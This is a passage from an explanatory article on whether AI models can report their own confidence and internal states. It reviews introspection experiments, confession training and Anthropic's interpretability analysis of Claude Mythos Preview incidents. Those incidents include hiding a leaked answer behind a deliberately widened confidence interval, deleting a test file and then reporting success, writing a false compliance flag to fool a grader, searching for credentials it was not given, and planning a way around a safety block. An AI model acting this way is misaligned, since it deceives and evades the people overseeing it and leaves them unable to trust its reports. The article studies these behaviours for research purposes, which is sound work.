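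The extra training taught the model to give high confidence on questions it usually got right and low confidence on those it usually got wrong. It also reduced accuracy to 49.7 per cent, and Cacioli tried this version only after the planned one had failed. Afterwards the model nearly always gave its confidence as either 5 or 95 per cent. Its 5-per-cent answers were right 22.3 per cent of the time and its 95-per-cent answers 77.1 per cent. It was now the reverse of Model B, fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones but about 17 or 18 points off in each group. A user could correct the figures by reading "95" as 77, but no such correction would help with Model B.

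### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. A right answer therefore earns credit, a wrong one loses the same amount, and declining scores zero.

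It also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates in autumn 2026 were 4 per cent each for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12 per cent of questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21 per cent correctly, so its rate was roughly 57 per cent.

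A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and in earlier results from Artificial Analysis the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1 per cent. Nearly four-fifths of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were right despite its high rate, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong.

Measures of guessing also differ from measures of stated confidence, because they depend on what the model does and ignore any confidence figure it gives. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, answers them all and gives its confidence as 60 per cent each time. If 60 answers are right and 40 wrong, its ECE is 0, but its hallucination rate is 40/40, or 100 per cent, because it declined no questions. Guessing is the best policy under the benchmark's scoring, since an answer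 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing. A model could also decline whenever it lacks the answer and still give badly calibrated confidence figures for the questions it does answer.

### A checked figure and the process behind it

Once someone has checked a model's stated confidence against enough outcomes, the confidence it states in a new answer is evidence of how likely that answer is to be right. The check has to cover similar questions, the same model and much the same prompt, since all of these affect stated confidence. Its results may also not carry over if the model has an incentive to misstate its confidence, as when Claude Mythos Preview deliberately widened a confidence interval.

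Even a well-tested confidence figure is not, by itself, evidence of how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model solves each problem and another copies the option that a professor recommends. If both are right 90 per cent of the time and state 90 per cent confidence in each answer, both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, and a reader can't tell from these figures which model solved the problems.

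If staff review 200 refusals that the shop's agent made with 95 per cent confidence and find that 190 were correct, they can reasonably trust that figure for similar requests. They still won't know whether the agent refused because of the date or the sale.

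## Planted concepts: whether models can report their own states

If the shop's agent writes that it felt torn about refusing the kettle refund, staff can't check that report by counting right answers, as they could with a stated confidence. To test such reports, researchers put a known state into a model and ask the model about it, then see whether the report changes when the state does.

### Concept injection

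The best-known experiment of this kind dates from October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. It is a form of steering. To get a vector for the word "bread", Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words:

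v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

where a is the recorded activation.

Without mentioning bread, the user explains in a later, unrelated conversation that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The software adds the vector at the same layer, with a chosen strength, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

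Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. With the concept injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although a model that raises them 3 per cent of the time would also get this result about one time in twenty.

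A positive report is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports an injection in 10 trials, all correctly. Of the 90 trials without a report, 40 contain an injection.

Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while strong ones dominated the reply, as when the model claimed to see a speck of dust. When the injected concept was "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

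Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that the vectors made the model more inclined to answer yes, but they did not do so on unrelated questions whose answer was no. The other was that the model claimed a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. When Lindsey invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

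### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the state is true | Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it "carried the 1" when adding 36 and 59 |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", which is true but learned in training |
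| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A steered model writes several sentences about bread, reads them, and concludes that bread is on its mind |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it | Researchers stimulate the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

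Concept injection tests accuracy and grounding directly, and the rule that the model must report detection before naming the concept addresses internality. The evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. A tendency to write "bread" is not enough for the model to answer whether anything unusual is happening, so it seems to need a further step. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not identify the representation itself.

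Even a successful report may be partly invented. The experiment can confirm that a concept was present and which one it was, but it can't confirm a description of that concept as "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows a model using an earlier state and making up a reason for it in the same reply. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended.

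### Noticing a change without recognising it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. They counted detecting a planted concept separately from naming it correctly.

| Model | Detection at the best layer | Right concept at the best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
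| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. On this view, a model names the concept correctly because the injection keeps making that word more likely as the model writes.

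Further tests distinguished detecting an injected concept from naming it. When the researchers made Qwen say the concept word earlier in the conversation, its rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned concepts injected at layers 50 to 90 much less often.

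At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no clear difference to how often the concept appeared, so continued injection can't explain all the correct names. The earlier injection may still have influenced the reply through the stored activations, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest, or the model may sometimes have recognised the concept. The repeated guesses of "apple" are good evidence about the trials in which the model guessed wrong, but they don't settle how it named the concept correctly in the successful trials.

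The researchers also found that injections make models agree to strange claims. At one of the better settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it detected real injections more often than it agreed to either claim. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself, so detection rates from those layers are not evidence of introspection.

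### An altered activation or an odd prompt

A model can detect that something is unusual without detecting a change in its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so "my activations have changed" and "something is odd here" are correct on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials with an odd prompt but no injection. The prompt describes the model as obsessed with, say, sushi and instructs it to bring every topic back to sushi.

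When given only two options, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9 per cent of trials with an injection and 48.5 per cent of trials with an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injected thought | Answer: manipulated prompt |
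|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama was almost as likely to attribute an injection to the prompt as to identify it correctly. The rows do differ, so its answers carried some information about what had happened, but hardly enough to rely on. With the other wording, its performance was close to chance.

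A model that fails this test may still be capable of introspection. A person can notice that her heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or fear caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that passing would not prove that a model introspects. They want evidence of second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activation values get large enough could detect injections reliably, but few people would call that self-knowledge.

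### From an injection to an answer

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the report. Their prompt lists ten labeled words. They inject a concept at one of the ten positions or nowhere, and the model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". They read the answer from the first token's probabilities, so they need no judge, and the model can't get clues from text it has already written. The results below use the digits 0 to 9, in order, as labels.

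| Model | Right position | "None" when nothing was injected | Right position with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Random guessing would find the right position 10 per cent of the time. The scores are high partly because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials. The scores also depend on the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama found the right position in 35.7 per cent of trials and wrongly reported an injection in almost 87 per cent of the trials without one.

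The researchers chose the injection layer that gave the best accuracy, which was the first layer for Llama and Gemma. An activation there is still close to the word it represents, so the injection might have worked like a change to the text. To check this, they replaced the word with the concept word and injected nothing. The models then located the change at most 11 per cent of the time, which makes that explanation unlikely.

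Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models reported the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent.

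This division resembles the one that Lederman and Mahowald found between detecting an injection and naming it. The two studies seem to conflict on another point. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors triggered no more reports than no injection at all, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection. But a mechanism could respond to concept-like vectors in general without distinguishing bread from sugar. Their task tested whether models could locate the injection, not whether they could identify it, so both findings may be right.

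Zou and colleagues also argue that spotting an anomaly counts as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. When they reset the gate heads, information about the position was not enough to produce a report, and they take this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues could reply that a switch followed by a pointer is still a fairly simple mechanism. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much the word "introspection" should require.

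Training makes detection far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a specially trained model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not seen in training, without false alarms. Macar and colleagues see this as a sign that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. Singh and colleagues point out that the training may instead install a detector for this one task.

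### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning they can know them in a way nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hungry person, who simply knows she is hungry, while others have to judge from her face or ask her. For a language model, the question is whether it can learn something about itself that an observer with the same text could not.

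In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked a similar question about people, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences such choices, and that when a person's explanation was right, it was because the common belief happened to be right.

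Their argument was about the causes of behaviour, and they accepted that people know a good deal about their own sensations and plans. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel in models that detect that a concept has been injected and then make up what it is.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict its own behaviour better than an outsider could. They trained one model to predict its own replies to hypothetical prompts, for instance whether a reply would have a particular property. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, but the first still predicted itself better. It may have worked out the reply it would give and then checked that reply for the property. This would be privileged access, since the second model can't run the first one's network. But as Singh and colleagues note, this method would not require the model to represent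 anything about its own states.

Song and colleagues challenged the claim that models have a special advantage in predicting themselves in 2025. According to Lindsey's summary, they found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and predict themselves no better than this similarity would suggest. In a hypothetical case, a model predicts its own answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, a close relative predicts them 69 per cent of the time, and an unrelated model 55 per cent. Comparing the model only with the unrelated one would suggest self-knowledge, but the close relative's score shows that a similar network can predict the answers nearly as well.

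Song and colleagues examined models' reports of their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. According to Aoki and colleagues, a model generally reported a high temperature when it had to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

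Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences by a model's activations and asked the model to predict which group each sentence belonged to. A probe given only the words, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

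Concept injection largely avoids these objections, because an observer reading the text cannot tell that a concept is present. It provides better evidence of privileged access than the prediction studies, but only of access to a state that researchers put there. Injections do not occur in ordinary use.

### Reports about learned preferences

Training can give a model a more natural state to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character scores an option by a hidden formula:

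score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where the x values describe the option, such as a washing machine's price and noise, and the p values are random weights. The model saw only which of two options each character preferred. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighed each attribute. It could not work out the weights from common sense, because they were random, or from its earlier choices, because they were not in the conversation.

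| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of its reports with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose, and nobody trained it on the descriptions. Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between reports and choices "faithfulness", but it measures only how accurate the reports are. The model might have learned a fact about each character and repeated it in its reports, without those reports having any link to whatever produced the choices.

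The researchers therefore looked for a shared cause of the models' choices and reports. They trained more pairs of models, one accurate and one inaccurate in its reports, and scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same parts matter for both, the two sets of scores should point in a similar direction. Over 32 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In a more direct test, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

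This is the closest any of these studies comes to checking a self-report without an answer key. It cannot yet be used to judge an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap and an accurate model with a low score might be reporting the truth by an unrelated route. The accurate models also all started from the later training checkpoint and the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so the groups differed in more than accuracy.

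### Trained confessions

OpenAI took a practical approach to self-reports in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After a version of GPT-5 answered a request, the researchers asked it for a confession, a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, another model judged the confession, and the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty. Admitting to misconduct did not lower the reward for the answer, so GPT-5 had less incentive to hide it.

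The researchers measured the accuracy of the confessions with tests designed to provoke particular kinds of misconduct, comparing what the model did in each test with what it confessed. OpenAI reports that, on average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of the cases with misconduct. If the model misbehaved in 200 of 1,000 tests and did not confess in 44 of them, it hid or missed 22 per cent of its breaches. If it misbehaved in 880 tests, the same 44 would be 5 per cent.

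A model can confess accurately without introspecting, because it can compare its instructions with the transcript as any outsider could. A confession made this way fails Lindsey's internality criterion, as did the list of broken rules that Jer Crane got from the agent that deleted his data. Such confessions can still save an investigator hours of reading.

Confessions would be better evidence of introspection if they covered influences that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or answer. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint without mentioning it, then confesses that the hint determined its answer. A hint test would show whether the confession is true. The researchers would also have to show the same conversation to a similar model, because that model might also guess that a professor's opinion was hard to resist.

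## Claude Mythos Preview: one set of incidents seen at all four levels

Anthropic found a case of concealment by Claude Mythos Preview while using the model internally, before releasing it to a small group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic had not provoked the behavior, whereas OpenAI provoked misconduct to test its model's confessions. The episode left evidence at all four levels, and the model's system card reports it in detail.

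### The leaked answer

An early version of the model had to estimate a number and was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer. According to Anthropic, the model submitted that figure without saying where it came from. It also gave a confidence interval (the range in which it expected the true value to lie) and made it wider than necessary, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

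| Level | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A broad query, results containing the answer, then a submitted figure | The model had the answer before it submitted one |
| Decision | Written reasoning that calls the access unintentional and discusses how the interval should look | The model chose the interval for the sake of appearances |
| Model | No worrying features during the query; features for cheating, and later for avoiding suspicion, once the answer had appeared | The query was a mistake and the concealment came afterwards |
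| Meta | A confidence interval, with no mention of the leak | The model reported more uncertainty than it had |

The written reasoning describes the concealment, so the features aren't needed to establish it. That reasoning is fairly credible here, because the training error that exposed some of this model's reasoning to the scoring system probably discouraged such admissions, if it had any effect.

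A calibration check would not have caught the false interval. The leaked value was apparently 0.917. If the model reported 0.917 with a range of 0.89 to 0.94, the true value would fall inside the range and the interval would count as a success. Over many such tasks, the model would at worst look underconfident.

Anthropic's card gives two versions of how the episode ended. In the summary, the model tried to solve the question independently and made sure its answer was not too accurate. In the detailed account, it submitted the leaked figure and widened the interval. The full execution log could show which version is correct, since it would contain the submitted number and any calculation before it, but the card includes only excerpts.

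### Whether the query was an accident

We can't tell from the log whether the model wrote the broad query by mistake or used the debugging as cover for looking at the records, because the command and its results would be the same in both cases. In its written reasoning, the model calls the access unintentional, but it might have written that even if it had looked on purpose.

Anthropic therefore examined the model's activations with two tools. One was a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The other was the activation verbaliser that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described, which turns an activation into text. When the model wrote the query, no worrying features were active. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, along with one that researchers had labelled "point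 of no return". At about the same point, the verbaliser produced the text "I cannot undo seeing this information". Anthropic takes the lack of worrying features during the query as a sign that the query was an accident.

No other level offers comparable evidence on this question, but its strength depends on how often the worrying features would be active in deliberate searches and in accidents, and Anthropic does not give these rates. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely and the features are active in 5 per cent of accidents. If they are active in 80 per cent of deliberate searches, their absence lowers the probability of a deliberate search from 50 to about 17 per cent. If they are active in only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 42 per cent.

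The autoencoder did have features for cheating, since they became active later in the same session. But in another episode, Anthropic drew a different conclusion when an autoencoder showed no relevant feature. The model was told not to modify test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Readouts at roughly 10 per cent of tokens referred to a grader, yet the researchers found no matching feature. They trusted the readouts and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. An autoencoder with such gaps might also lack a feature for a search disguised as debugging.

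Engineers could gather behavioural evidence on whether the broad query was an accident by restarting the model many times from just before it wrote the query. In half the runs, they would tell it that the forbidden records contain the answer, and in the other half that they contain something irrelevant. If the model wrote the broad query equally often in both halves, an accident would be more plausible.

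When the model wrote that its access had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. These features are harder to interpret because Anthropic also believes that the access really was unintentional. Both can be true if the model was using a true statement to justify keeping the answer. Alternatively, the features might respond to any excuse for taking something, honest or not.

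### Screening the training transcripts

Some of the other cases came from a systematic search through transcripts of the model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. Researchers pick features that match a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, by comparing pairs of texts with and without the concept.
2. For each sampled transcript, a program finds the highest activation of each feature.
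3. It flags the transcript if that activation is in the top 1 per cent relative to a comparison set.
4. Software built on a Claude model groups the flagged transcripts. The researchers discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People read the most worrying groups that remain.

Anthropic says it never used the activations directly as a training signal. Doing so might teach the model to misbehave without activating the feature, which is the same problem that scoring written reasoning creates.

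A threshold like this flags some harmless transcripts by design. If the training transcripts resemble the comparison set, each feature will flag about 1 in 100 of them. With 50 independent features, about 40 per cent of transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). The later steps remove many of these transcripts, but also select for cases that look suspicious. The published examples therefore can't show how often an active "deception" feature accompanies actual deception.

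In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files as part of a code change. A bug in the training scenario left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic accepts that the solution was valid but worries that training on it could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong.

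Judging from the log alone, most people would call this a sensible workaround. Nobody had meant to forbid deletion, and the task called for it. The model may have treated the missing tool as a prohibition, in which case the feature reveals something the log does not. Or the feature may respond more broadly to improvised substitutes and apologies. Researchers could rerun the task with explicit permission to empty the files. If the feature stayed just as active, the moral reading of its label would be doubtful.

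In another training episode, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts, but the model used macros anyway. At the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to True, though nothing in the script used that variable. Anyone who reads the script can tell that the statement is false. The model's visible text did not mention any check, but readouts at the variable's tokens described a "compliance marker" for potential checkers and a trick to mislead them. Anthropic interprets the variable as an apparent attempt to fool an automated grader, and says it did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected the output.

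The readouts add less here than they appear to. Most programmers would suspect the same thing if they saw a false label at the top of a script full of macros, and the verbaliser might have inferred it from the script. A less sinister possibility is that the model turned the instruction into a variable before it began and then failed to follow it. It would help decide between these explanations to suppress the model's representation of a grader and check whether the model still wrote the variable.

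### What happened when researchers amplified a feature

Anthropic did run interventions on other incidents involving destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the action and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times, while steering it with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, the positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

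Anthropic suspects that positive states push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. Even if this explanation is wrong, an auditor who relied on signs of distress to predict destructive actions would have looked for the wrong signal.

The clearest warning against inferring intentions from features comes from a session in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked at one of the riskiest steps. If this feature simply drove the search, amplifying it should have produced more searching.

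| Steering of the feature | Credential search | What the model tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Less often | Continued the task by ordinary means |
| Amplified | Much less often | Called the task unsafe and refused |

In some other settings, moderate amplification made a forbidden action more common, and stronger amplification then made it rarer. Anthropic proposes that such features represent both the dangerous action and something bad about it. In its account, weak amplification makes the action more salient and so more likely, until at higher strengths the negative association leads to refusal. Anthropic supports this by reporting that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented intense negative emotions, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the closest. Their cosine similarity to the feature was only about 0.13, which may be above chance in a large model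 but is still small.

An engineer who finds this feature active therefore can't tell whether the model is about to take the risk or refuse. Measuring the strength of the activation doesn't resolve this unless someone has found the strength at which one effect replaces the other in that setting.

Similar results exist for models that anyone can download. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, judging by the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, but none did when the feature was strongly amplified. At half that strength, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully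 coherent. Steering a feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on the texts that most activate a feature describes when the feature is active, which may differ from what it causes. They also found that common checks for broken output missed the problem in some settings where the model's vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Steering can therefore damage a model in ways that look like a change of mind. But Anthropic reports that refusals appeared well before its model's output degraded, and explicit refusals that identify the danger are hard to explain as damage alone.

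### From an active feature to awareness

In its summary of the cover-ups, Anthropic concludes that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written reasoning left this unclear. It has several grounds for this. The features and the readouts often agreed, although they came from different methods. Anthropic considers a concept that recurs in the readouts at several tokens to be solid evidence that the activations represent it. In the leaked-answer episode, the features changed when the model first had something to hide. The steering experiments show that some features of this kind affect behaviour.

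This is good evidence that information about rule-breaking was present in the network and could influence its output. But the claim that the model was aware of its own deception also requires that it applied the idea of deception to its own action and meant to mislead someone. A network processing a novel about a thief may also represent theft, which is why Anthropic's screening discards fiction. Even in a real coding session, a feature might respond to the subject of a passage without representing a judgement about what the model is doing.

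In one of Anthropic's own cases, a safety check blocked an action, and the model acknowledged that the block was right but then planned a way round it. Features for evasion and policy violations were active, yet the readouts described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention itself, not a belief that it was wrong. The same caution applies to the features in the leaked-answer episode, but there the remark in the written reasoning about the interval is separate evidence of an intention to mislead.

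The labels are also interpretations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model commonly writes them. In the paper's example, a feature was labelled as responding to first-person verbs about the passage of time, such as "growing", but its strongest activations suggested verbs that go with parts of the body. A similar mistake with a label like "strategic manipulation" could make an ordinary workaround look like bad faith.

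In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the Cambridge astrophysicist Peiris raises a related doubt about the emotion vectors. Peiris points out that Anthropic published features and readouts but no emotion vectors for the cover-ups, and emotion vectors but no features for a set of failed tasks. In those tasks, a "desperation" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one.

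Anthropic treats this as a sign that negative emotion may drive bad behaviour. Peiris suggests that the vector may instead track having few options left, which people tend to describe in emotional language. The vector's activation would then fall because the model had found a way forward, and it would not have caused the shortcut. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the cover-ups. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring for emotions would miss this kind of misconduct.

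That test would be useful, but it would not settle whether the account based on situations is correct. Peiris also largely accepts the labels on the concealment features, which are open to the same doubt. A "concealment" feature might track the situation of someone who has broken a rule and could be caught, whatever that person then decides to do.

To test for intent in the leaked-answer episode, researchers would need to intervene at the point where the model chose its interval. They could suppress the features for avoiding suspicion and check whether the model then disclosed the leak or gave a narrower interval, then compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size. Anthropic reports steering for the destructive actions and the credential search, but not for this episode. Even after a positive result, researchers would have to judge whether the model's reasoning was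 misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that it may be hard to say whether some reasoning counts as misaligned, even with perfect interpretability.

The incidents are also weak evidence about the released model. All the severe ones involved earlier versions, which had not yet had some of Anthropic's most effective training. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version. Monitoring can miss cover-ups, so the true rate may be higher.

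Anthropic trained the model, built the tools, chose the cases and interpreted the results. Because it published embarrassing episodes, Anthropic is less likely to have been hiding the problem, but publishing them doesn't show that the labels are correct. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the model's activations.

### What the June 2026 system card added

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. This time Anthropic ran its probes on every training transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also explained more carefully that a readout alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The card's executive summary makes the stronger claim that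 the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

Some of the new cases did not involve breaking rules. In one, the model ended a supposedly exhaustive search after a single tool call. The readouts referred to an exhausted token budget, which suggests a cause that the model never mentioned. A counter in the transcript showed 2.43 million tokens remaining, so any belief that the budget had run out was false. Suppressing the representation of a limited budget would test this explanation better than changing the counter, which the model already seemed to be ignoring.

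The card also reports the kind of causal test that the false macro label episode lacked. Anthropic steered a version of the new model away from representations of being graded, in coding environments with easily exploited graders. The model's output then contained fewer claims that it had followed instructions, fewer virtuous remarks about its own conduct, and fewer minor choices flagged as judgement calls. Its training reward also fell. The content of its solutions changed much less than their presentation.

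The variable No_macro_used looks like a declaration of this kind, so the result makes Anthropic's reading of it more plausible, even though the experiment used a later model. The version Anthropic steered also differed from the released one in ways that could matter. Its sparse autoencoders again failed to find grader awareness, which is another reason not to put much weight on an autoencoder's failure to find something.

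For an outside view of the June assessment, Anthropic gave another of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The reply was favourable, but it mistakenly described the section as being about "my alignment properties". Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly too positive. A review by the developer's own model can catch omissions, but it does not replace independent access.

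The most direct evidence about the leaked answer came from behaviour. In tests on its internal systems, Anthropic found that every Claude model it tried sometimes hid that it had seen data it had been told not to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when the researchers described doing so as cheating. Mythos 5 was dishonest about as often as the others, but it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models did. These tests didn't require feature labels, because the researchers knew what each model had seen and could compare that with its report.

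## A hidden objective: which kind of access lets auditors find the cause

Nobody planned the leaked-answer episode, so Anthropic could not check its interpretation against a known cause. In an auditing game, researchers know the cause because they train a model to have a particular flaw, which auditors then try to find without being told what it is. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that behaved oddly in dozens of ways for a single reason (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this early work relied crucially on access to the model's training data.

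### How the model got its objective

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses during training. People can't rate millions of responses, so developers collect a smaller number of human comparisons and train a second network to predict them. In the usual form,

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

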